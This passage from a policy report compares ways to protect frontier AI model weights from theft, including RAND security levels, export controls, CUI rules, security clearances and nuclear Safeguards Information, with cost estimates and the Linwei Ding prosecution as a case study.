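RAND also listed CMMC Level 3 as a future SL3 measure, before the Defense Department had settled its contents. The final version would improve several ratings in the table, but it doesn't require approval by two people or continuing personnel screening, both of which RAND recommends at SL3. A Level 3 contractor would be close to SL3 protection against outside criminals but further from it against its own staff.

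### What export conditions added

The security conditions for ECCN 4E091 applied only to copies stored abroad. By the author's comparison, they included measures from two of RAND's security levels: an insider threat program and storage on devices that no other organisation used (SL3), and FedRAMP High controls (SL4). BIS also limited how fast data could leave, as RAND does at both levels.

BIS's six-month limit came to about 63,000 bytes per second for a one-terabyte model. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 is about 40 times stricter. It would allow data equal to no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size to leave a protected site in a year, or roughly 1,600 bytes per second for the same model.

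RAND is cautious because a thief can store each weight less precisely, in 4 bits, and still have a model that works fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size, so at a transfer rate that would let a thief take the full model in six months, the copy would take about six weeks.

A limit that low would let only a handful of people chat with the model from each protected site, which helps explain why the experts disagreed about it. Some called rate limits an incredibly useful defence that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to that work. BIS's allowance for narrow interfaces avoided this problem, but it relied on those interfaces having no flaws.

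### Deterrence and the case of Linwei Ding

Export control could also protect weights through fear of punishment. The licence requirement itself won't stop a thief, but a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison. That threat could deter an engineer with a career and a family in the United States. It matters much less to an intelligence officer who works from another country and will never stand trial. It also works only if the thief expects to be caught.

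The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as a software engineer at Google, is one example. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, began founding another, and told potential investors that Google's technology could be copied and modified to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

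The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into one system. As far as the published charges show, they did not include model weights.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). They later expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. None of them came under export law, even though a lawyer from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section worked on the case.

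In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he did so because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. The trade secret convictions stood. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

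Each remaining count carried up to 10 years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing.

The case gives supporters of an export control on weights one good argument. The espionage counts failed for lack of proof that the defendant meant to help a foreign government, and an export charge does not require that proof. If someone stole controlled weights and sent them to China, prosecutors would have a serious charge to bring, though they would still have to prove an unlawful export or release. That might have been difficult with Ding, whose lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial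 Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

The threat of prison did not deter Ding. Stealing trade secrets was already a crime with a long maximum sentence when he began copying. Another offence with a longer maximum would probably make little difference to someone who expects to get away with it. However, a single case cannot show how many other engineers the law has discouraged, and Ding's sentence is not typical of all such thefts. The Justice Department reported a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count after transferring more than 3,600 files from a California company. Some of the technology involved helped the government detect nuclear missile launches, and a judge might consider the theft of a dangerous model's weights similarly grave.

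The government has started to use sanctions against thieves and buyers abroad. Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people responsible are outside the reach of American courts. In February 2026 the administration imposed the first sanctions under a 2022 law aimed at intellectual property theft. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned organisations at five. Sanctions can make stolen technology less profitable for a company that wants to do business internationally. But they cannot recover a model, and they put no sales at risk for an intelligence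 service that wants the weights for its own use.

The files Ding took would fit on a small memory stick, so a limit designed to stop a terabyte from leaving would not have caught them. Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts might have stopped them, and it is one way to meet the SP 800-171 requirement on where CUI can flow.

### What each system screens for

The experts RAND interviewed worried about insiders more consistently than about most other threats. An employee may act out of greed or anger, or because a foreign government has threatened relatives back home. SL3, not SL2, is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop such people.

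CUI rules require people to have a lawful government purpose for access, which in practice usually means a work reason. This keeps out people who don't need the weights for their work, but it does little to stop a researcher who works on the model every day and has decided to sell it.

Export control restricts access mainly by nationality, which the cases of Ding and Gong show is an unreliable guide to who might steal. Ding, a Chinese national, was the kind of employee the deemed export rule targets. But if the files had been weights under ECCN 4E091, the exemption for permanent employees would have let Google give Ding access without a licence. Gong had both US and Chinese citizenship, so the rule would have treated Gong like any other American engineer.

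Neither the rules for Controlled Unclassified Information nor export controls include the background investigation behind a security clearance. That investigation can draw on information an employer never sees, so it might reveal an undisclosed job with a foreign start-up. But people with clearances can still be spies. RAND's examples of insiders include Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, who held clearances while spying for Cuba and Russia from inside the American government.

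A private company can still do much of this work. For SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and an easy way to report concerns. It cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues don't need clearances to notice such behaviour, but they need to know whom to tell, and someone has to act on the report.

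### What developers say about their own security

A second RAND report on the subject, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security profession. It also reviews the frameworks in which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

Some developers had already acted on those promises. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections when it could not rule out that its newest Claude model could help someone develop biological weapons. Google tightened security for a version of Gemini that was close to being able to assist in damaging cyberattacks.

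The frameworks differ in how they assess a model's abilities, when they call for more security, and which measures they require. Mitch and colleagues found that the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft frameworks drew on a mix of sources, including RAND's own levels, National Security Agency guidance, and SP 800-53, the federal catalogue behind the CUI standard. The sources they list do not include SP 800-171, the CUI standard itself. Other developers had disclosed less, or doubted that the danger justified strong security.

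Developers have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the largest can afford excellent security teams, but Mitch and colleagues doubted that this would be enough against the most capable states. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind a competitor that does not, and former employees of leading developers had described a lax attitude to security, driven by the wish to move quickly.

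A framework also states what a company intends to do, which is not evidence that a particular attacker would fail. To know whether a developer could stop a criminal syndicate or only an opportunistic hacker, an outsider would need the results of independent break-in tests. Anthropic did not promise any in its 2026 commitments to the government.

The CUI standard would probably add few defences for a developer that has already implemented a framework based on RAND's levels or SP 800-53. It would mainly add a legal duty, with a written security plan and a score that the government could check. A smaller company that fine-tunes models for an agency may have no framework of its own, so the standard's 110 requirements could greatly improve its security.

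## What the lighter tiers cost compared with clearances

The government charges a little over $6,000 to investigate someone for a Top Secret clearance, which is small next to an AI researcher's pay. The larger burdens are secure buildings, months of waiting, and the loss of staff who can't apply because they aren't citizens. The CUI rules avoid most of these burdens. Export control requires no background investigation or special building, but it can still exclude foreign staff.

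### Clearances

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations. DCSA (2025) set these prices for the year that began on 1 October 2026:

| Service | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigation for an agency outside the Defense Department** | $455 | $5,890 |
| **Investigation and decision for the Defense Department** | $735 | $6,240 |
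| **Continuous checks afterwards for the Defense Department, per year** | $94.80 | $94.80 |

DCSA adds $990 to its investigation fee if it has to make inquiries abroad, $1,056 if a Secret case calls for a longer interview, and $74 to screen for foreign risk. A Secret clearance for a naturalised engineer who needed all three would cost the Defense Department $2,855 instead of $735. Employers do not pay these fees, as the recruitment guide *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days* points out, so taxpayers cover them.

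The employer bears the cost of waiting for a clearance. In 2026 the average contractor employee waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. For Top Secret, the investigation took 97 days, and officials took another 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance.

Official government-wide figures look better because they have traditionally left out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, averaged 148 days in early 2026, and moderate-risk cases, which include Secret, averaged 85. The targets are 75 and 40 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). GAO has found the government's data on waiting times too unreliable for proper oversight, so all these averages are approximate.

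The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work on a preliminary decision, before vetting is complete, although only about half of agencies supplied data. A researcher who starts this way may still have to wait for access to classified information, and might spend the first months on unclassified projects.

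#### Secure buildings

The most sensitive intelligence work takes place in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that resists break-ins and electronic eavesdropping. Ordinary Secret work can use simpler rooms. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Large SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, and small or complicated ones often cost more than $1,000, according to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026).

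A company that needs new offices would have spent part of that money anyway. ClearanceJobs reports that the security features alone add between $50 and more than $1,000 per square foot. FEMA's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025) estimated that one SCIF at an emergency centre in Virginia would cost $6 million to $8 million and take two years.

A finished SCIF still needs government approval. For its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, collected evidence from defence companies and industry groups. Companies reported waiting several months to more than a year for approval, and said the wait could differ greatly between similar buildings with similar paperwork. They also said a connection to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, frequently took two years. These companies want a faster system,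 but their accounts match the complaints in other surveys. In one survey of more than 800 companies, 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*.

An AI developer could face two further obstacles. If it has significant foreign investors, the government must review their influence, which MITRE found commonly takes 40 weeks or more. A new entrant may also need a secure building before it can win the classified work that would justify having one. To help, the Defense Department plans to provide about 50 mobile SCIFs that companies can share. These might suit a team that needs a meeting room, but probably not one that needs a training cluster.

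#### The bar on non-citizens

Researchers who aren't citizens, including green card holders, can't get a security clearance, however much money and time a developer spends. In rare cases the government gives a non-citizen with unusual expertise a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret. A developer could not staff a research group this way.

### CUI

CSIS notes that people often confuse two costs of CUI compliance, meeting the security standard and proving compliance with it. The FAR Council estimated the cost of meeting the standard for companies outside the defence sector, and Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Controlled Unclassified Information Rule Standardizes and Extends Cybersecurity Requirements* gives the figures. The Defense Department estimated the cost of CMMC, its program for verifying compliance, in its final rule (Federal Register, 2024).

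| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting SP 800-171, first year** | $175,700 | $683,400 |
| **Meeting SP 800-171, each later year** | $103,800 | $574,000 |
| **Level 2 self-assessment, over three years** | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| **Level 2 outside assessment, over three years** | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| **Extra Level 3 measures, one-off** | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| **Extra Level 3 measures, each year** | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

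The Defense Department left out the cost of meeting SP 800-171 at Level 2, because its contractors were already supposed to comply. An AI company that had never done defence work would have to pay both to meet the standard and to be assessed. The Small Business Administration counted total compliance costs, and its estimates for small companies were much higher, at up to about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one (SBA (2026)). It published them on the day the department suspended outside assessments, in support of that decision.

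Most of the first-year estimate for a larger company is for 5,720 hours of labour, or nearly three people working full time. The FAR Council made this estimate with an ordinary contractor in mind, so a company with thousands of AI chips, unusual networking equipment and hundreds of checkpoints would probably pay more, though it could limit the cost by keeping the CUI weights on a small, separate cluster.

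GAO warned that even the ordinary cost might lead smaller contractors to leave the defence market, according to Butzel's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*. An agency might then find fewer small AI firms willing to fine-tune a model for it.

### Export control

BIS charges nothing for a licence application. Its regulations require a decision within 90 days, but that period can be paused, for instance while officials check the recipient. The company spends staff time preparing the application and loses whatever work the researcher cannot do while waiting.

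Before a company can apply, it has to know which employees count as foreign persons and which country each one belongs to for export purposes. It must ask carefully, because American law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. A company that excludes green card holders from controlled weights just to be safe could break employment law even while complying with export law.

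The company then has to keep the weights away from anyone without a licence. On a shared cluster, that means separate storage, separate accounts and only authorised administrators, since an administrator can often read every file. It may also mean separate meetings. Nobody has published a good estimate of what this costs an AI developer, and the cost would depend heavily on how the company had already set up its systems.

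### An invented research group of 500

Suppose 500 researchers all need to work with one set of weights, and 40 percent of them are foreign persons. The headcount is invented. The comparison covers three years and rests on these assumptions:

- **People:** the group has 240 citizens, 60 green card holders and 200 foreign persons, and nobody joins or leaves.
- **Clearance rule:** everyone needs Top Secret. All the citizens pass at the Defense Department's standard price, and no foreigner gets an exception. The company builds 150 square feet of SCIF for each cleared person at $500 per square foot.
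- **CUI rule:** the company meets SP 800-171 at the FAR Council's estimate for a larger company and assesses itself. The agency sets no nationality limit.
- **Export rule:** every foreign person needs a licence, with no exemption for employees. Checking someone's status takes two hours and preparing an application takes 40. A separate system needs one full-time administrator and the same spending on equipment and software as CUI compliance. All labour costs $95 an hour, the FAR Council's rate.
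- **Left out:** AI chips, electricity, guards and outside lawyers.

No current rule matches the export case, though the June 2026 letter briefly put Anthropic's foreign staff in this position.

| | Clearance rule | CUI rule | Export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct cost over three years** | $1.6 million for vetting, paid by the government, and $18 million for the SCIF | $1.9 million | $1.7 million |
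| **Delay** | About eight months for people; probably more than two years for a new SCIF | Up to a year to meet the standard | None for 300 people; about three months or more for the other 200 |
| **People excluded** | 260 | None | Between none and 200, depending on how many licences BIS grants |

The SCIF's cost is the least certain figure. Jamison (2025) reported that a planned headquarters for military cyber forces in Maryland will provide 750,894 square feet for 2,437 people, or about 308 square feet each. At that ratio, the company's SCIF would cost about $37 million. If the company needed new offices anyway and required only basic protection, the extra cost could be as low as $1.8 million.

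The export rule costs about as much as the CUI rule, but the CUI money goes into encryption, logging and other defences, while the export money goes into finding out who is foreign and keeping those people out. Almost half of the export money, $760,000, pays for licence applications. A company could save that sum by excluding all 200 foreign researchers instead of applying, although this cheapest way to comply is also the most restrictive.

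A narrower export rule would do less damage. If it applied only to citizens of countries under an American arms embargo, and 50 of the 200 came from those countries, the company would need a quarter as many licences and could lose at most 50 people.

### Why exclusion can cost more than investigation

Under the clearance rule, investigating the 240 citizens costs about $1.5 million, or $5,760 for each of the 260 people the rule excludes. If a researcher costs the company $300,000 a year (another invented figure, and a modest one at a leading developer), $5,760 pays for about a week of work. Excluding someone would almost certainly cost the company more, since it would have to find the person other work or hire a citizen as a replacement.

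Adding the SCIF and the continuous checks raises the figure to about $75,000 per excluded person, or three months of work. Excluding people could easily cost more than that, particularly if those who leave know the model best.

Waiting for clearances can also cost more than the investigations. The 240 citizens would together wait about 160 working years. If the wait reduced their output by only a tenth, the company would lose 16 years of work, worth $4.8 million.

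The size of the loss depends on how many AI researchers are foreign, which is hard to measure. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. By that measure, more than 60 percent came from abroad.

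However, the country where a researcher earned a first degree does not determine citizenship. Many of these researchers will have become citizens or permanent residents, and the conference includes university researchers as well as company staff. The figures are also four years old. They make 40 percent a plausible share of foreign persons in a research group, but a particular company's share could be much higher or lower.

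A nationality rule can also do harm beyond the loss of the people it excludes. A research team that loses two of its five members may not be able to finish its project. Some of the people excluded would go to competitors, possibly in the countries the rule was meant to keep the technology from.

### Whether the lighter tiers avoid the cost of clearances

If the ordinary CUI standard is enough, the group in the example keeps all 500 researchers and needs no SCIF. It can start within about a year, or sooner if it already has good security.

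An agency could remove much of this advantage by marking the weights NOFORN. The company would then lose the same 260 people as under the clearance rule, without the benefit of background investigations on the rest.

The saving also shrinks as the required security rises. The Defense Department's estimate for the extra Level 3 measures comes to about $33.5 million over three years for a larger company, more than the SCIF in the example. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Level 3 estimate covers stronger computer security and the SCIF estimate leaves computers out. Still, serious protection against foreign states can be expensive even when the weights are unclassified.

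Export control requires no clearance investigation or SCIF, but it may still exclude employees. That depends on whether BIS exempts them and how freely it grants licences. With a broad exemption like the one in the 2025 rule, the company would lose hardly anyone. Without one, it could lose 200 people, not many fewer than the 260 it would lose under a clearance rule.

All three rules would cost less if fewer people needed direct access to the weights. Suppose officials classified only the weights, and 20 citizens managed them while everyone else used the model through a restricted interface. Investigating those 20 would cost about $125,000, and a small SCIF at $1,000 per square foot would cost $3 million. The other 480 people could keep working whatever their nationality, although some research on the model's internals would become harder.

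### When exclusion is the purpose

Supporters of nationality limits would argue that excluding some researchers has value in itself and shouldn't be counted only as a loss. A foreign government has more power over its own citizens than over Americans, especially if their families still live there. Investigators also struggle to check the past of someone who has spent most of their life in a country that will not cooperate. On this view, keeping such people away from the most dangerous models justifies losing the work they would have done.

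This argument is stronger for model weights than for most technology, because a single theft is irreversible. Suppose the theft of a model would do $1 billion of damage, and the company would lose three months of work for each of the 200 foreign persons it excluded, worth $15 million in total. Excluding them would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a theft by at least 1.5 percentage points. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the damage might be far greater, so a much smaller reduction would be enough.

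But this benefit justifies the exclusion only if less burdensome controls could not provide it. If any of the 500 researchers can copy the weights alone, removing 200 of them might well reduce the risk by that much. If copying requires several people's approval and the network blocks large transfers, each researcher poses much less risk, so excluding them achieves much less. A nationality limit is also easier to justify for citizens of a few hostile states than for all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Japanese. The case for a broad exclusion is therefore weakest at a company that already controls who can copy its model.

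## Designing a stronger tier below classification

Congress could make AI developers protect their own weights without classifying the weights or requiring clearances. In 1980 it passed a similar law for nuclear plants, which protects unclassified details of how a plant guards against theft and sabotage. The law binds the private companies that run the plants, and people who see the details must pass a background check much lighter than the one for a clearance. The CUI program imposes no such requirements on information that a company holds for itself.

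### Safeguards Information at nuclear plants

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of "safeguards information". The NRC licenses civilian reactors and other users of nuclear material, and safeguards information covers these licensees' security plans, their procedures for tracking nuclear material, and the location of vital equipment. Examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* include alarm layouts, patrol routes, passwords and the arrival times of armed responders.

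The NRC can restrict this information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national security by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. It must apply the minimum restrictions needed. Whenever it issues a rule or order under section 147, it must tell Congress what it is protecting and why lesser restrictions would not be enough. Courts can review whether the section applies. Anthropic asked for a statute of this kind after the June 2026 letter.

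A companion section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires any licensee, applicant or other person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information to protect it. A consultant who receives a plant's alarm layout therefore has to guard it as the plant does, and the NRC can fine people who don't hold an NRC licence.

#### Storage and computers

Someone with authorised access must stay with Safeguards Information while it is in use. At other times, it must be kept in a locked container with no outside markings that identify its contents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a bank safe-deposit box qualifies, and so does a padlocked steel filing cabinet in a building with controlled access.

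The computer rules are stricter. Companies may process the information on a stand-alone computer that cannot connect to any network unauthorised people can use. Unless the computer is in a locked container, it must start from a removable drive, which staff lock away after use. Anyone who emails the information must encrypt it with a FIPS 140 method that the NRC has approved.

A commercial AI model could not run under these rules as written, because its servers have to accept questions from the public. The rules would suit a backup copy or a model still in testing. The NRC can approve other computer systems, and a law for weights would need similar flexibility. It might include an allowance for narrow interfaces like the one in the 2025 export rule.

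#### Fingerprints and trustworthiness

To see Safeguards Information, a person must need it for their work, undergo a fingerprint-based FBI criminal records check, and be "trustworthy and reliable". The company normally makes that last judgement itself, using a background check that covers at least the FBI record, past jobs, education and personal references.

The company pays the fee and sends the fingerprints to the NRC, which forwards them to the Attorney General and returns the results. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access* also protects the person under review. A company cannot reject someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissed charges, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome. It cannot use the record to discriminate by national origin, race, religion,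 sex or age. Before a final refusal, it must show the person the record and allow at least 10 days to begin a challenge.

None of these conditions involves citizenship. In the hypothetical research group of 500, all 200 foreign persons could go through the check on the same terms as their colleagues, whereas a clearance rule would exclude them and the 60 green card holders.

The check is also much less thorough than a clearance investigation. FBI records would usually reveal little about someone who had spent most of their life abroad. The rules set no schedule for repeating the check, while RAND recommends screening people with access to weights every six months. Linwei Ding began dealing with Chinese start-ups after joining Google, so a single check at hiring would have missed those dealings.

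#### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation per day, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A 30-day violation could cost a company about $11.2 million, more than the combined total of the five False Claims Act settlements described earlier.

Wilful violations are crimes, whereas ordinary CUI has no general criminal penalty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 20 years if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors could bring the two-year charge without the kind of proof they lacked on the espionage counts against Ding.

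#### What the nuclear model leaves out

Safeguards Information describes how a plant protects its uranium, and other NRC rules cover the uranium itself. Weights resemble the uranium more than the security plan. A law for AI would therefore need two parts, one on guarding the weights and one on keeping a developer's security arrangements confidential. The nuclear rules are a useful precedent for the second part because they protect the portions of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses.

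The NRC also knows whom it regulates, since nobody can run a reactor without its licence. AI developers need no such licence, so a government that wanted to protect weights would first have to find out which companies held them, probably by making developers register.

### Related laws on nuclear weapons and transport

In 1981 Congress passed a companion law on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which covers the government's nuclear weapons work. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* lets the Energy Secretary prohibit the spread of facility designs, security measures and some declassified weapon designs. Anyone who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation and the same criminal penalties that apply to Safeguards Information.

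The same information falls under a CUI category when an agency holds it, so information can carry a CUI label and also be covered by a statute that binds outsiders. Congress could protect model weights in the same way. A model that reproduced one of the protected weapon designs might already fall under the 1981 law.

Transport law has a looser test. The U.S. Code's *Sensitive security information* directs the Transportation Secretary to prohibit disclosure of information obtained or developed while ensuring security if releasing it would be "detrimental to transportation safety". The wording does not limit the ban to government files. The Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration have similar powers over port and aviation security.

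Senators later worried that people were using this ban on disclosure to hide unrelated information, and a Senate report gives preventing such misuse as the purpose of the *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act*. AI developers could be tempted to do the same, for instance by withholding embarrassing safety tests as weight-security information. A law for weights should cover the files and the measures that guard them, but not findings about what a model does.

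### Five ways to protect weights

The nuclear approach is one of several open to the government, and some of the others need no new law.

| Option | Authority needed | Whom it covers | Security gained | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New CUI Specified category** | A law, regulation or government-wide policy that sets out the controls | Agencies, and anyone who holds weights for them | Strong, if the controls go well beyond SP 800-171 | It leaves out a developer's own copy |
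| **Statute modelled on Safeguards Information** | An act of Congress | Everyone who holds covered weights | The highest, with background checks | Cost, and government control over private research |
| **Terms in federal contracts** | Government purchasing rules | Developers that sell to the government | Moderate, and higher for sensitive uses | A developer can turn down the business |
| **0Y521 export classification** | Existing export law, if the Defense and State departments agree | Exporters, and perhaps employers of foreign staff | None directly, though licences can carry conditions | It does not make anyone secure American servers |
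| **Voluntary standard with government help** | None | Developers that choose to take part | Uneven | Nobody has to comply |

A new CUI category would be most useful for national laboratories and contractors. Controls specific to that category could also settle the dispute over stricter requirements from the 2019 audit.

#### A statute or contract terms

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical, health care and other industries, then sketched four approaches for AI. Under the strictest, which resembles nuclear regulation, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would register each model, assess it and submit a security plan. The institute would assign a risk tier, inspect the site, attempt break-ins and require quarterly risk reports. It could fine a developer or suspend its operations.

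They rated this approach highest for security and likely compliance, but it was the only one they rated low for limiting the burden on industry. They also thought it was the most likely to produce defences against foreign states.

The second proposal uses federal purchasing. A branch of FedRAMP would authorise AI developers at three levels, depending on how sensitive the government's use is. An outside assessor would check each developer, and the government could withdraw the authorisation.

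One advantage of contract terms over a CUI label is that an agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer secured every copy, including those that serve ordinary customers. Section 1513 gives the Defense Department a reason to write such terms for the AI it acquires. But a developer that earns most of its income from private customers can do without the government's business, and stricter terms would probably lead more developers to refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 showed that a leading developer may reject a condition even when it risks losing federal sales.

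#### A temporary export classification

BIS created the 0Y521 series for items that warrant export controls but fit no existing entry. Under BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments to add an item. They must find that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. BIS then publishes a description of the item, and exporters need a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. Exporters cannot contest the classification through the ordinary appeals process.

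The control lapses after a year unless BIS extends it. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed an international control on the item. Further extensions require the head of BIS to find that they serve national security or foreign policy.

BIS already used the series for AI in January 2020, when it listed software for training neural networks to recognise objects in geospatial imagery. Under the table in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, that software would become EAR99 in January 2023 unless BIS reclassified or relisted it. As of June 2026, the table contained only one other item, an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, and its date had also passed.

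This series is the temporary classification that Mayer Brown suggested for AI models. BIS would have to place weights under either the series' software entry or its technology entry, and that choice would decide whether the deemed export rule restricted foreign employees. BIS could also add a licence exception for sites that met security conditions, if the other two departments agreed. That would bring back much of the 2025 rule, including its weakness on domestic storage.

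#### Voluntary standards

Mitch and colleagues' other two approaches rely on developers' consent. In one, an industry consortium sets a standard, has outside firms audit its members, and lists those that pass in a public registry. Companies join voluntarily, but members must follow the rules. In the other, the government helps with standards, shares intelligence about threats, and gives developers more access to its penetration testers and personnel vetting programs.

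Vetting may be the most valuable of these offers because government investigators can see information that employers cannot. But a developer under pressure to release its next model first can skip all of them.

These measures can work together, and the government could start with contract terms and voluntary vetting while Congress debates a statute. But only a statute would bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, exports nothing and does not volunteer for vetting.

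### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Mitch and colleagues' report is the most detailed recent proposal for securing developers' models. Most of the others are proposals for binding rules on AI safety in general, and protecting weights would be only one part of those rules.

On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They asked Congress to have the government, rather than companies, set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, and to require independent audits. They also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The letter does not specify how developers should store or guard weights.

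Senators were considering a narrower power that month, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This "duty of care" could extend to theft if Congress counted a stolen model as a harm that developers should prevent. But developers would have to work out what was reasonable, and without a technical standard the secretary would have little basis for judging their proof.

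*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to a graded system like the nuclear one. It proposes hazard levels for AI, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each requires within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at weapons factories.

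A scale like this would let the government require strong protection for a few dangerous models and little for the rest. Six months is a short time to agree on it, given that RAND's experts disagreed about which measures would stop a state attacker.

### Objections

#### Cost and competition

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could favour rich companies, keep small ones out of the market and slow American developers but not Chinese ones. The concern about small companies is serious if a law covers everyone who adapts a model, but weaker if it covers only the most capable models. Even the Defense Department's estimated cost for its Level 3 measures is modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

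The objection that these controls slow research is harder to dismiss. Limits on copying weights change researchers' daily work, and a competitor without such limits might move faster. But if that competitor steals the weights, the developer loses much of its lead.

Companies have also objected to vague rules. When BIS proposed the 0Y521 series, some called the test for adding items too subjective and three years of control too long. BIS answered that it had deliberately set a fairly high threshold, and the short list of items supports this. A law for weights could not rely on the same restraint, because new models would keep meeting whatever threshold it set.

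#### Open-weight models

A law that protects weights from theft has to specify whether a developer may still publish them. In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies across many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

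The 2025 export rule did not restrict publication, and a new law could do the same. The law would then stop a spy from stealing a model that its developer could lawfully publish. One defence of this is that developers rarely publish their most dangerous models, and that a company's own choice deserves more respect than a thief's. That defence fails if a developer publishes a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To prevent that, the government would need the power to forbid publication, which raises constitutional problems that a storage rule mostly avoids.

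#### Free speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes, and courts have applied it to computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court in California held in 1999 that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its encryption rules first. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

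Weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but people don't read weights that way, so a court might treat weights as a machine part. But scientists also publish weights so that others can test and build on their results, and a ban on publication would stop them from sharing the models their papers describe.

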